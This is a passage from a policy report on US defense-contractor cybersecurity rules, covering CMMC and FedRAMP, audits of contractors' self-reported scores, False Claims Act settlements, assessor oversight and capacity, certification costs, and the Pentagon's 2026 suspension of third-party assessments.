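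FedRAMP is winding down the traditional route. All providers must follow the Consolidated Rules from 1 January 2027, according to FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026), and FedRAMP will accept no new Rev5 applications after 11 June 2027. Existing Rev5 certifications are due to stay active until at least the end of 2028. But on 1 December 2026, FedRAMP announced further steps to close them out, so companies may have to move sooner than they expected.

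FedRAMP had planned to pilot 20x for Class D, the most demanding class, in late 2026. It has since postponed the pilot until January 2027 and extended that phase of the work until at least June, according to the compliance firm Lazarus Alliance's *FedRAMP 20x Phase 4 Is Open* (2026). If the June deadline for Rev5 holds and the pilot runs long, Rev5 may close to new Class D services before 20x opens to them. The May 2026 preview of the rules also excluded companies that run their own data centers from 20x, because the process assumes that a service runs on infrastructure FedRAMP has already certified.

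### Defense contractors in the cloud

CMMC uses FedRAMP's results only for cloud services that hold a contractor's CUI, which need FedRAMP Moderate approval or its equivalent. This should save work, because the contractor doesn't have to examine the cloud provider. But The Cyber AB told the Pentagon in August 2026 that the relationship between the two programs was "fraught with confusion".

A machine shop that wants to store its drawings online must first work out whether its provider is a cloud service, because the FedRAMP rule covers only cloud services. The Cyber AB complains that the regulation leaves this technical judgment to the contractor without enough guidance.

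The shop then has to look the service up in FedRAMP's marketplace. A listing alone doesn't show that a service is certified, because providers can appear there while they are still preparing for certification. The CMMC rule requires "Moderate", while FedRAMP now awards "Class C", and a service may hold a Rev5 certificate, a full 20x certificate or one from the easier pilot. The Cyber AB says FedRAMP's changing versions are a significant source of the confusion. A shop also needs validated encryption for its CUI, so under the new encryption rule it would have to check which data the provider encrypts that way.

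If the service isn't in the marketplace, the shop has to judge whether it is equivalent. A Pentagon memo from December 2023 describes the evidence required, which The Cyber AB calls extensive. An equivalent service may not have any open items in its remediation plan, though an authorized one may, according to PreVeil, which sells encrypted email and file storage to more than 3,000 small and medium-sized defense contractors. The stricter rule makes some sense, because a federal official has reviewed and accepted the authorized service's weaknesses. Nobody in government has done so for the equivalent service, and a machine shop is in no position to accept a risk on the Pentagon's behalf.

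PreVeil relies on FedRAMP equivalence for its own product and would gain from looser rules. It wants DIBCAC, the Pentagon's assessment team, to review services that rely on it centrally twice a year and to have discretion over less critical gaps. Its complaint about duplication is still fair, since FedRAMP exists to prevent repeated reviews of the same service. Cloud providers have to send their full security files to thousands of customers, and PreVeil reports that C3PAOs have examined its platform in more than 100 customer assessments.

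The Cyber AB goes further and suggests letting the Pentagon recognize cloud services that have neither FedRAMP approval nor its equivalent. The Pentagon could give weight to commercial certifications such as ISO 27001, an international security standard, or check only the controls that matter for CUI. Small contractors would then have more services to choose from, but someone would still have to confirm that the commercial assessment covered the systems that hold the CUI.

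FedRAMP does not currently count equivalence toward any class of certification, according to the consultancy Elevate Consult's *FedRAMP Controls*. A provider that has met the Pentagon's test for equivalence must therefore apply to FedRAMP separately if it wants a certificate that civilian agencies can use.

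## What happens when self-reported security is checked?

Before CMMC took effect, the Pentagon mostly relied on contractors' own statements that they met NIST SP 800-171. Government auditors and assessors examined some firms, and in the cases on public record they often found much less security than the contracts required. Those cases come from small samples and legal settlements, so they show how wrong a self-report can be but not how often self-reports are wrong.

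### The inspector general's audits

In June 2018 the Secretary of Defense asked the department's inspector general to find out whether contractors were protecting CUI on their own networks. The auditors picked 26 of the 12,075 contractors with Pentagon contracts worth at least $1 million, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019). They dropped 17 of these because the contract had expired, involved no CUI, or kept the CUI on government equipment. They then added a firm from an earlier audit to see whether it had fixed its problems. They tested controls at nine of the resulting ten firms and reported only on a security incident at the other.

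All nine had deficiencies:

- Eight left idle sessions open too long and did not properly limit failed login attempts.
- Seven did not enforce strong passwords.
- Six were slow to fix known vulnerabilities.
- Six did not protect CUI on removable media.
- Three did not produce and review the activity reports that might reveal an intruder.

The audit's summary also reports that seven firms did not enforce multi-factor authentication, but its detailed findings show gaps at all nine. Two did not use it to control access to networks holding CUI, and the other seven had workstations without it. CMMC does not let a firm defer that requirement, so all nine would probably have failed a Level 2 assessment under today's rules.

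The auditors tested security controls rather than self-reported scores, because contractors did not have to report a score until late 2020. Their findings therefore show that firms had not done what their contracts required, but not how far any firm had overstated its compliance. The auditors also found that contracting offices had no process for verifying a bidder's security before awarding a contract and did not always know which contracts involved CUI. Contractors had little reason to expect that anyone would notice a gap.

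Later audits found similar problems. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Common Cybersecurity Weaknesses Related to the Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023) summarizes five audits that the office published between 2018 and 2023, covering 29 contractors. One of them examined how two contractors protected the Pentagon's AI data and technology. Weak authentication, unfixed vulnerabilities and unprotected removable media each turned up in four of the five audits. Twenty-four recommendations about contracting officials' oversight were still open in October 2023, some after four years.

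### The missing comparison

From 30 November 2020, contractors seeking new contracts involving CUI had to score themselves against the 110 requirements and report the result to the Pentagon. The rule did not apply to existing contracts unless the Pentagon modified them to extend the work, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Protection of Military Research Information and Technologies*. But for the first time, the Pentagon had a score from each firm to compare with its own findings.

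DIBCAC, which the Pentagon set up in 2019, could make that comparison. By October 2024 it had assessed 357 organizations, including the major prime contractors, according to the Federal Register. It gives priority to firms that support critical programs, to cyber threats and incidents, and to requests from Pentagon leaders, so these organizations are not a random sample. It typically schedules a visit three to six months ahead so that the firm can prepare, which makes a very bad result harder to excuse.

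The Pentagon did not report in that rule how the 357 organizations' own scores compared with DIBCAC's. The Cyber AB told the Pentagon in August 2026 that the department has "empirical evidence" that self-assessment does not work, but it gave no figures. A list of reported and assessed scores, with the firms' names removed, would settle much of this argument. Without that list, the best public evidence about scores comes from firms that the government accused of fraud.

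### When a false score becomes fraud

Under the False Claims Act, anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for government money is liable to repay it and to pay damages. In these cases the claim is an ordinary invoice. Suppose a machine shop's contract requires it to follow SP 800-171, and the shop knows that it doesn't. With each invoice, the shop is billing the Pentagon for protected work that it isn't providing. The government does not have to show that anyone stole the drawings.

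"Knowingly" covers deliberate lies and reckless disregard for the truth, but not honest mistakes. A contractor found liable can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty of up to $27,018 (in 2023) for each false claim. Fifty false invoices could bring about $1.35 million in penalties, even if the government's loss was small.

The government often learns about these cases from insiders. A private person can file a sealed complaint on the government's behalf and, if the case succeeds, collect 15 to 30 percent of the money recovered, according to the Whistleblower Law Collaborative's *Our Successes*. The Justice Department investigates and can join the suit. It also opens its own cases based on hotline complaints, inspector general referrals and reports of cyber incidents. In October 2021 it launched a Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative to pursue contractors that misrepresent their security.

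### The MORSECORP case

MORSECORP, a software developer in Cambridge, Massachusetts, worked for the Army and the Air Force. Its case is unusually well documented because the company admitted the main facts when it settled. The Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million to Settle Cybersecurity* lists those facts.

From January 2018 to February 2023, MORSECORP did not fully implement the controls its contracts required. For most of that time, it used an outside company to host its email without making sure the host met security requirements equivalent to FedRAMP Moderate. Until January 2021, it also lacked a consolidated security plan for each of its systems.

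In January 2021, MORSECORP reported a score of 104 out of 110. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its real score was -142, but MORSECORP left the 104 in the Pentagon's database. Under CMMC's point values, a firm has to fail at least 56 of the 110 requirements to score -142.

Kevin Berich, MORSECORP's head of security, sued the company and its chief executive in January 2023, according to the law firm Foley (2025). The government then subpoenaed the company about its security practices. MORSECORP corrected its score in June 2023, three months after the subpoena and 11 months after the consultant's warning. In March 2025, it agreed to pay $4.6 million, of which Berich received $851,000.

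This was the first False Claims Act settlement based on a contractor's failure to promptly update its score after an outside assessment produced a lower one, according to Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025). The Pentagon continued to see the old score because the consultant reported to MORSECORP. CMMC's design closes this gap by having the private assessor send its results to a Pentagon database. Without a similar requirement, an AI developer that commissioned a private security review could keep a bad result to itself.

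### LOGZONE, 2026

LOGZONE, a logistics company in Huntsville, Alabama, supported a Navy property program under two contracts. It reported a perfect cybersecurity score of 110 in October 2021. Government assessors from DIBCAC scored it at minus 170 in February 2024, according to Arnold & Porter's *Not So Perfect* (2026). The law firm found no mention of a whistleblower in the settlement papers and thinks the gap between the scores probably drew the Justice Department's attention.

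| | MORSECORP | LOGZONE |
|---|---|---|
| Score the company reported | 104 (January 2021) | 110 (October 2021) |
| Score from the outside assessment | −142 (July 2022) | −170 (February 2024) |
| Who made the assessment | A private consultant | DIBCAC |
| What led to the case | A lawsuit by the head of security | The government's assessment |
| Settlement | $4.6 million | $507,144 |
| Did the company admit the facts? | Yes | No, it settled allegations |

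The government alleged that LOGZONE had lacked important controls since May 2021, five months before the company gave itself a perfect score, though its security may also have worsened in the more than two years between its two scores. A score of minus 170 means failing at least 76 of the 110 requirements. LOGZONE may have partly met some of these, because missing one assessment objective is enough to fail a requirement, but a careful self-assessment seems unlikely to have produced a perfect score.

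The payment also gives a rough idea of what the government thinks missing security is worth. The Navy paid LOGZONE $682,193 during the period in question, and the settlement treated $253,572 of that, or about 37 percent, as restitution. LOGZONE agreed to pay twice the restitution, which was still less than it had received under the contracts. If the government had won damages of $253,572 at trial, they would have been tripled to $760,716, before any penalties.

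### Why self-assessments run high

A firm might overrate its security for reasons other than fraud. The Cyber AB said its own self-assessment was lax because staff are reluctant to report gaps that look like their own failures. It wrote that the hardest part was getting a "proper and unvarnished accounting" of its security. The Cyber AB has an interest in this conclusion, but it was admitting its own weakness. It also had good reason to prepare well, because failing its own standard would have been embarrassing.

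That explanation doesn't fit MORSECORP very well. The company had known about its low score for months, and its own head of security sued. A simpler explanation is that a contractor needs a score on file to win work and may worry about how a low one looks.

Honest confusion probably explains much of the rest. In the 2019 audit, the system administrator at one small contractor believed that multi-factor authentication was not standard for small businesses and caused them financial hardship. An official at another firm thought strong physical security made it unnecessary. Both were wrong about what their contracts required, but neither was hiding anything from the auditors. Cybersecurity Ventures cites an industry survey in which fewer than 60 percent of contractors had read the cybersecurity clause, and half of those who had read it found it hard to understand.

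Pentagon offices disagreed about how much the department could demand of contractors. The inspector general wanted contractors to use passwords of at least 15 characters and to lock accounts after 15 minutes of inactivity. The Pentagon's deputy chief information officer replied that federal rules on CUI prohibited the department from requiring this. Some of the firms that the auditors faulted for weak passwords may therefore have thought, with some reason, that they were complying.

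The scoring method can also turn modest misunderstandings into large errors. A firm might believe it has met all 320 assessment objectives when it has missed one in each of 20 five-point requirements. It would have met about 94 percent of the objectives, but its correct score would be 10 instead of 110. This could explain a 100-point difference, but hardly the 280-point difference in LOGZONE's case.

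### Were these firms typical?

The firms in these cases may be worse than average. The government has little reason to sue a contractor whose score is off by five points, so settlements show the most extreme errors. DIBCAC may also choose to assess contractors it expects to have problems. Summit 7's *A Perfect SPRS Score Turned Into a $507K Settlement*, a podcast from a cybersecurity vendor, claims that perfect scores attracted DIBCAC's attention and that the Pentagon used assessments to check suspicious ones. If so, DIBCAC's results would exaggerate how inaccurate self-reports are in general.

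Other samples probably lean the opposite way. Cybersecurity Ventures published an early analysis of contractors that knew about the security clause and wanted to comply. None had implemented every control, and on average they had implemented 39 percent of them. Large companies averaged nearly 60 percent. Firms that had never read the clause would presumably have done worse. It seems safe to conclude that incomplete compliance was common, but the share of contractors that materially overstated their scores remains unknown.

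Many contractors do tell the Pentagon that they fall short of its requirements. In a survey of 302 defense contractors described by MeriTalk (2026), the average reported score was 51, up from 33 a year earlier, but CMMC requires at least 88 even for conditional status. Only 65 percent of those that had submitted a score were very or extremely confident that it was accurate, down from 94 percent in 2024. Firms may have become less certain as they learned what the requirements involve.

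### Could penalties do the job alone?

If the penalties for lying about security are large enough, contractors might report truthfully without anyone certifying them. The MORSECORP and LOGZONE cases do not rule this out. Both companies submitted their scores no later than October 2021, the month the Justice Department launched its initiative, so neither had seen the settlements that followed. A contractor submitting a score today knows much more about the risk.

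Kiteworks (2026), a security vendor, surveyed 273 firms in roughly the two weeks after the Pentagon suspended CMMC's third-party stage. It found that 84 percent were worried about False Claims Act liability for an inaccurate score, and 92 percent had brought in legal or compliance reviewers, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Kiteworks Report Finds CMMC Readiness Gap Among Defense Contractors*. Among the firms with the weakest compliance, 80 percent were confident that their scores would survive a review. Kiteworks ranked compliance from self-reported facts, so the ranking is imperfect. Still, the result suggests a limit on deterrence, because a penalty for fraud does little to correct a firm that sincerely believes its score is right.

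Penalties also depend on someone discovering the error. DIBCAC took about five years to complete 357 assessments, while the Pentagon expected more than 8,000 medium and large firms to need outside certification. A whistleblower has to understand the firm's security and be willing to sue an employer.

DIBCAC could instead check a random sample of self-reported scores each year, which would cost less than certifying every contractor. Any firm might then be checked, including one that had made an honest mistake, and the Pentagon would get its first unbiased estimate of how many scores are wrong.

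## Who are the assessors, and how reliable are they?

DIBCAC is too small to visit every contractor, so CMMC's designers gave most of the outside checking at Level 2 to private firms. The Pentagon and two private organizations, The Cyber AB and ISACA, share the job of making sure those firms are competent and honest. ISACA is a professional association that certifies individuals.

### Who authorizes whom

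| Body | Its job | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon's CMMC program office | Sets the requirements for assessors and oversees The Cyber AB | The Pentagon's inspector general and GAO |
| DIBCAC | Assesses the networks of The Cyber AB and of would-be C3PAOs, and carries out Level 3 assessments | The Pentagon's inspector general |
| The Cyber AB | Authorizes and accredits C3PAOs | The program office, DIBCAC and other accreditation bodies |
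| ISACA | Trains and certifies individual assessors | The Cyber AB |
| C3PAOs | Assess contractors at Level 2 | The Cyber AB and DIBCAC |

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Accreditation Body* section allows only one accreditation body for CMMC at a time, so assessment companies (C3PAOs) can't shop around for a lenient one. But the Pentagon doesn't pay the current body, The Cyber AB, for this work. The Cyber AB funds itself partly through fees from the C3PAOs it supervises, so it loses income if it expels a bad one.

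A firm must meet all 12 requirements to become a C3PAO, according to DoD OIG's *Audit of the DoD’s Process for Authorizing Third‑Party Organizations* (2025). The Cyber AB handles ten, including two fees, proof of insurance, a review of foreign ownership and a check that the firm has qualified assessors. The Pentagon handles the other two. Its program office looks into the people behind the firm, and DIBCAC assesses the firm's own network against the 110 requirements of SP 800-171.

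Some firms that applied to become assessors have badly failed the check of their own security. In December 2022, DIBCAC found that one candidate had not met 23 of the 110 requirements and had never done the risk assessments it needed to decide which vulnerabilities to fix. But passing shows only that a firm can secure its own network, which is a different skill from judging someone else's.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *CMMC Third-Party Assessment Organizations (C3PAOs)* section gives a newly authorized C3PAO 27 months to comply with ISO/IEC 17020, an international standard for inspection firms. The Cyber AB has to meet a similar standard for accreditation bodies, ISO/IEC 17011. It missed the original deadline in its contract, April 2023, and the Pentagon later moved the deadline to 24 months after the CMMC program took effect, which meant December 2026 at the earliest. The Cyber AB could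 therefore authorize assessors for years before it had to prove that it met the standard for doing so.

Individual assessors take courses and exams, and their certification lasts three years. According to GAO, a lead assessor also needs at least five years of experience in cybersecurity, five in management and three in assessment or auditing. Every Level 2 assessment needs a lead assessor, at least one other certified assessor, and another from outside the team to review its work.

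FedRAMP has traditionally relied on the American Association for Laboratory Accreditation (A2LA) to accredit its 3PAOs. A2LA is a nonprofit that also accredits laboratories and inspection firms in many other fields, so it depends much less on a single government program than The Cyber AB does.

### What the inspector general found

In January 2025 the Pentagon's inspector general published an audit (DODIG-2025-056) of how C3PAOs obtain authorization. The auditors randomly picked 11 of the 48 C3PAOs that The Cyber AB had authorized by September 2023 and read their application files. They concluded that the Pentagon had not made sure the process worked.

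In all 11 cases, The Cyber AB had not properly confirmed that the firm employed the people it needed. Where a C3PAO used outside contractors, The Cyber AB read their contracts. For people the firm said it employed, it asked for a work email address and checked that the address followed the firm's usual format. An address can keep working after its owner leaves, and it does not show what job the person does.

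At four of the 11 firms, The Cyber AB had not verified that the person in charge of quality control was certified. Its chief executive told the auditors that The Cyber AB did not strictly enforce the requirement because it did not think the job called for technical skills. Pentagon officials said they had told The Cyber AB about the requirement, but they never put it in writing. Two files also lacked the signed agreement and code of conduct, which may have disappeared when The Cyber AB changed computer systems in 2022. The auditors warned that without these documents The Cyber AB could not enforce the removal of a C3PAO that broke the rules.

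The auditors also watched DIBCAC assess three candidates. They disagreed with it about one requirement, that a firm must disable accounts after a set period of inactivity. One candidate had not set a period, but DIBCAC passed it because the company had only two employees. DIBCAC later admitted this was a mistake. A second candidate had a rule for individual accounts but none for shared ones. DIBCAC defended passing it by saying that the company's cloud service did not allow shared accounts, but gave the auditors no documents to prove this.

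The auditors therefore disputed two of DIBCAC's 330 judgments, which is a good record for work of this kind. But a candidate has to meet every requirement, so on the auditors' reading two of the three candidates should have failed. Assessments of contractors have nearly the same problem, because one wrong judgment on a five-point requirement is enough to certify a firm that should have failed.

The auditors studied how C3PAOs got their authorization and did not check any C3PAO's assessment of a contractor, so their findings don't show that C3PAOs assess contractors badly. Some of the problems predate the current rule, which requires quality reviewers to be certified assessors. The program office told the auditors that every C3PAO would have to go through authorization again before starting assessments under that rule.

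The Pentagon was slower to accept that its own oversight was weak. The auditors' main recommendation was a quality check covering the entire authorization process. The acting chief information officer replied that the ISO standard and regular contact with The Cyber AB already provided assurance. But the standard does not cover the steps DIBCAC and the program office carry out, and the program office admitted it did not review The Cyber AB's authorization records for accuracy. According to DoD OIG, eight of the audit's ten recommendations, including the quality check and the review of employment records, were still open in April 2026.

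### Is there a shortage of assessors?

GAO's March 2026 report, numbered GAO-26-107955, looked at whether the Pentagon had a complete strategy for CMMC. It judged the planning documents against seven elements, such as goals, costs and responsibilities, and found six of them in place. The weak spot was planning for things the Pentagon does not control. GAO identified three of these:

- The private sector might not supply enough assessors.
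- Contractors, especially small ones, might leave defense work because of the cost.
- NIST might change the standard, as it already has with Revision 3. The Cyber AB and the body that certifies assessors said they could need up to a year to update their training and exams.

Pentagon officials told GAO that they had not planned for such factors because they were outside the department's control. They said senior officials could waive the assessment requirement if there were too few assessors. GAO was unconvinced, since waivers would not add assessors and frequent waivers would defeat the program's purpose. The Pentagon agreed to make a plan, but GAO still listed its recommendation as open in April.

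In July, Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, gave "severe shortages in third-party assessment capacity" as one reason for suspending CMMC's third-party stage, MeriTalk reported. Some cybersecurity vendors had been claiming that there were enough assessors. Summit 7's *There Are Enough CMMC Assessors, Contractors Just Aren’t Ready* (2026) argues that many assessors had free time because too few contractors had done the work needed to pass.

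| Date | C3PAOs | Certified assessors | Level 2 certificates to date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 48 | – | – | DoD OIG |
| December 2025 | 92 | 633 | – | GAO |
| June 2026 | – | 1,013 | 1,717 | Summit 7 |
| August 2026 | Over 110 | Over 1,100 | About 2,000 | The Cyber AB |

Summit 7's hosts assume that a team of two assessors completes two assessments a month and that a quality reviewer can handle four. Each team therefore takes up two and a half assessors, counting its share of a reviewer. June's 1,013 assessors could form about 405 such teams. The hosts halve the number of teams because many certified people don't carry out assessments. At two assessments each, the remaining teams could complete about 405 a month. C3PAOs issued 279 certificates in June, or 69 percent of that capacity.

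This estimate probably overstates the idle time, because assessors also spend time on contractors that fail and so receive no certificate. It also depends heavily on how fast the teams work. If each team managed only one assessment a month, the same method would give a capacity of about 225 a month, which is fewer than the certificates C3PAOs actually issued in June, so the teams must work faster than that.

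ISI Defense, another vendor, put capacity in February at 1,496 assessments in *CMMC Bottleneck coming* (2026), and said contractors used 8 percent of it. That capacity is almost four times Summit 7's figure for June, when there were more assessors. Both companies sell CMMC preparation services to contractors, so both benefit from saying that contractors aren't ready. Waiting times would be better evidence than either estimate. Summit 7's hosts say that C3PAOs keep reporting open slots, but the hosts give no numbers.

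Assessors seemed to have some time to spare in June 2026, before most contracts required outside certification, but there may not have been enough of them for the full program. The Pentagon expected roughly 76,000 firms, most of them small, to need a C3PAO's certificate eventually. At 279 certificates a month, certifying the firms that still lacked one at the end of June would take about 22 years.

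Assessors would never catch up at that rate, because a certificate lasts only three years. Issuing 279 a month would keep about 10,000 certificates current at any time. Keeping 76,000 current would take more than 2,100 assessments a month, seven to eight times the number of certificates issued in June.

But June's rate is a poor guide to the future. Summit 7's hosts say that monthly output had recently grown by roughly 15 percent and then 20 percent, and many contractors had no reason to buy a certificate until a contract required one. On Summit 7's assumptions, 2,100 assessments a month would require about 5,300 certified assessors. If the number of assessors kept growing by 60 percent every six months, as it did in the first half of 2026, it would reach that level in the spring of 2028. If it grew by the same number of people each month instead, it would take until early 2032. The Cyber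 AB expected enough capacity by the end of 2028, which is possible but would require rapid growth to continue for more than two years.

The Pentagon's rules slow that growth. Every assessor must pass a government background investigation that takes several months. The Cyber AB calls this a bottleneck and wants to replace the investigation with a commercial background check. FedRAMP doesn't require the same investigation for assessments at its Low and Moderate levels, and contractors' employees handle CUI every day without one.

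The Cyber AB would also let one person carry out a small assessment, with a second reviewing the work. On Summit 7's assumptions, using this arrangement everywhere would raise capacity by two-thirds if one assessor could work as fast as two. But there would no longer be a second person who sees the contractor's systems firsthand and might catch a mistake.

"Severe shortages" therefore seems a poor description of the supply of assessors in July 2026, though shortages in 2028 are a reasonable worry. The suspension may make a future shortage more likely. Assessors invested in training and equipment expecting demand from contractors, and The Cyber AB warned that assessors could not survive another long wait while the Pentagon rewrites its rules.

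### Who picks and pays the assessor

Spare capacity is good for contractors in a hurry, but it also means assessors have to compete for customers, and one way they can do that is by offering an easy assessment.

CMMC's conflict-of-interest rules deal mostly with people who advise contractors as well as assess them. No one may take part in certifying a firm they helped prepare for a CMMC assessment within the past three years. C3PAOs must keep a record of the organizations that received consulting services. The Cyber AB's directors and staff must disclose conflicts to the Pentagon and stay out of CMMC work for a year after they leave.

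The accreditation body has itself faced criticism over conflicts of interest. In 2021, when its board members could work as CMMC consultants, a critic told Nextgov that this looked "pretty swampy" (*DOD's Cybersecurity Accreditation Partner Working to Address Conflict of Interest Issues*). A contractor in a dispute with its C3PAO could have been paying a board member who had power over that C3PAO's future. A board member replied that they were committed to ethical conduct.

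The three-year ban applies to each client separately, so a C3PAO can still advise some contractors and assess others. ISI Defense says assessors spend much of their time on advice and practice assessments because so many contractors are unready. Two C3PAOs could also refer clients to each other and assess the firms the other had prepared. The ban would not stop them, though the general duty to avoid apparent conflicts might.

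The ban also doesn't address the more basic problem that the contractor chooses and pays its C3PAO. The Cyber AB presents this as an advantage, because a contractor can hire an assessor without filling in a government form. But a C3PAO known for failing its clients may soon lose business. About 80 percent of C3PAOs are small businesses, which can't easily afford to lose a large customer.

The safeguards are better at catching assessments that are too harsh than ones that are too lenient. A contractor that thinks it failed unfairly can appeal to the C3PAO and then to The Cyber AB, but one that passed when it should have failed has no reason to complain. The quality reviewer might notice the mistake, but works for the same C3PAO. The Pentagon will send DIBCAC to reassess the firm only if someone raises a doubt.

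### Evidence from polluting factories in India

Some of the best evidence on this conflict comes from environmental audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that changed this arrangement for randomly chosen plants and kept it for the rest.

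Under the old system, auditors routinely reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. The experiment changed several things at once. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could no longer pick a friendly one. A central fund, rather than the plant, paid auditors a fixed fee. Independent teams later repeated the measurements at some of the plants, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate reports.

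Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The plants also polluted less, and the largest reductions came from the worst polluters. This second result matters more, because the purpose of an audit is to change what the plant does. Because the changes to the audit system were introduced together, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Most of the improvement might have come from repeat measurements alone or from random assignment alone.

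In Gujarat, as in CMMC, a firm needs a passing result and pays whoever decides whether it gets one. The pressure on a C3PAO may be greater, because a failed assessment can make a contractor ineligible for a contract. But Gujarat's old system was unusually corrupt, and there is no comparable evidence that C3PAOs routinely falsify results. The experiment is good reason to expect some leniency when clients pay their assessors, though not necessarily as much as in Gujarat.

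Security is also harder to measure than pollution. A second team can check a pollution reading by putting an instrument in the same chimney, but a Level 2 assessment involves up to 320 separate judgments. Honest experts can disagree about these, as DIBCAC and the inspector general did over inactive accounts, so a different result in a repeat assessment would not prove that the first assessor was dishonest. Repeat checks would work best for facts such as whether every administrator account uses multi-factor authentication. They could also use the evidence files that contractors already have to keep.

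Repeat checks would be the easiest of the changes tested in Gujarat to add to CMMC, because DIBCAC already has the power to reassess some firms. Rechecking a random 5 percent of the roughly 2,000 certificates would mean about 100 assessments. DIBCAC averaged around 70 a year in its first five years, so it would need more staff or a shorter test limited to the most serious requirements. Assigning assessors at random and paying them centrally would be a much bigger change. The Pentagon would have to set the fees or collect the money itself, and contractors could no longer shop around for a lower price.

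## What does certification cost, and why was CMMC's third-party stage suspended?

By the Pentagon's estimates, an outside assessor's fee is less than a third of what a small contractor spends to get a CMMC Level 2 certificate, even if the firm's security is already good enough to pass. A firm with weak security has to spend much more. The Pentagon cited the program's costs as the reason for suspending the third-party stage in July 2026, and much of the argument since has been about which of those costs outside assessment causes.

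### Three different costs

A small contractor has to fix security weaknesses, prepare evidence for the assessor and pay for the assessment, according to a 2026 analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*.

Fixing weaknesses can be the most expensive part. A machine shop might need new login tools, encryption and a separate network for its drawings, and then pay every year for licenses, monitoring and updates. Contractors that hold CUI have had to do this since the end of 2017, whether or not anyone checked. But a shop that put it off has to pay for everything at once when an assessment approaches, so it understandably sees the bill as the cost of CMMC.

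Preparing evidence mostly takes up staff time. In August 2026, the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of companies that sell commercial products to the government, sent the Pentagon anonymous accounts of this work from its members. One company wrote that it may have to describe the same safeguard in its security plan, its policies, its configuration records and several other places. If a software vendor renames a setting, the company has to correct all those documents, even though the safeguard may work as before. The company estimated that building and maintaining a compliant system can take a small business a substantial part of a full-time job, or more, not counting consultants.

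The Pentagon estimated that a small company would spend about $102,000 on its first Level 2 certification, including about $31,000 for the assessor and the rest for the company's own preparation, paperwork and time. CSIS notes that the estimate leaves out new equipment, security staff and repairs to a deficient network, because the Pentagon assumed that the company already met the standard. Contracts do require this, but auditors' findings suggest that contractors often fall short.

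Real quotes can be higher. Lyndon Lattie, who runs the five-person company SmartCert, told a House subcommittee in November 2026 that his firm had received a quote of just under $200,000 for preparation, the assessor and any necessary fixes, according to MeriTalk. That is almost $40,000 per employee.

The highest cost estimates come from the Small Business Administration (SBA), the federal agency that supports small firms. SBA (2026) estimates that total compliance costs can reach about $593,800 per certification for a small firm that needs an outside assessor, and about $388,600 for one that may assess itself.

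| Amount | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About $31,000 | The assessor's fee for a small firm | Pentagon estimate, from CSIS |
| About $102,000 | The fee plus the firm's own preparation and time, if it already meets the standard | Pentagon estimate, from CSIS |
| Just under $200,000 | Preparation, assessor and fixes for a five-person firm | Testimony, from MeriTalk |
| Up to about $388,600 | All compliance costs with self-assessment | SBA |
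| Up to about $593,800 | All compliance costs with an outside assessor | SBA |

People often confuse these figures. SBA estimated total costs, but Washington Technology's *CMMC suspension caught industry off guard, but the reasons did not* (2026) reported the estimate as "the cost of a third-party assessment", which would make the assessor about 19 times as expensive as the Pentagon expected. By SBA's figures, a firm that assesses itself would still pay about 65 percent of the total, so removing the outside assessor would save about $205,000. Even that saving is twice what the Pentagon estimated for the whole certification process, and SBA's announcement does not explain the difference.

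The cost of meeting the standard depends partly on who checks compliance. Several companies told the coalition that assessors and consultants disagree about what satisfies a requirement. A small manufacturer wrote that this uncertainty pushes firms toward expensive government versions of cloud services, even where an ordinary commercial service might be secure enough. The government versions do provide security, but firms might choose cheaper services if they were not worried about the assessor.

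### Who ends up paying

Contractors can recover some of this money from the Pentagon. Stacy Bostjanick, a Pentagon official working on CMMC, said in March 2025 that contractors are "going to pass" the cost "on to the government", according to Federal News Network's *DoD shepherds CMMC through Trump deregulatory initiative* (2025). She was helping program managers prepare for higher prices.

How easily a firm can recover its security spending depends on its contracts. Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the government pays the firm's allowable expenses, which may include some of that spending. A firm with fixed-price contracts has to build the cost into future bids, and it gets the money back only if it wins. CSIS reports that companies asked the Pentagon to state that it would reimburse the cost of renewing a certificate, and the Pentagon declined.

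Suppose the machine shop spends $102,000 on a certificate that lasts three years, or $34,000 a year. If it sells the Pentagon $1 million of parts a year, it can recover the cost by raising prices 3.4 percent. If it sells only $200,000 a year, it has to raise them 17 percent and may lose the work to a larger rival. A company seeking its first defense contract is worse off, because it must pay before it has any defense income. The Pentagon's claim that CMMC keeps out new suppliers is therefore plausible even if the assessor's fee is modest.

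FedRAMP's traditional route may take a year or more, but a cloud provider can spread the cost across many agencies, while a CMMC certificate covers only one contractor's systems. Defense contractors presumably pay some of that cost through higher prices. The small manufacturer in the coalition's letter listed moving to FedRAMP-authorized and government-oriented products among its five main burdens, citing higher license fees, consulting and retraining.

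### How the Pentagon stopped the rollout

The Pentagon had already reworked CMMC once after industry complaints. It began an internal review in March 2021 after receiving about 750 public comments on the first version (Federal Register, 2024).

SBA started pressing the Pentagon about the later version in 2025. It said small manufacturers considered CMMC one of their most burdensome regulatory problems, and that many firms had left defense work or were considering leaving. It also warned that more than 120,000 small businesses would have to comply through a system with "only about 100 approved assessors". This overstates the shortage, because there were about 100 assessment companies but more than 1,000 individual assessors, and many of the small businesses would have needed only to assess themselves.

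On 13 July 2026 Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, suspended Phase 2 and all later stages of the rollout. In *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), the Department of War cited SBA data and said that compliance was driving innovative companies out of the defense industry. Davies added that there were too few assessors to meet the November deadline, according to the department's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (2026).

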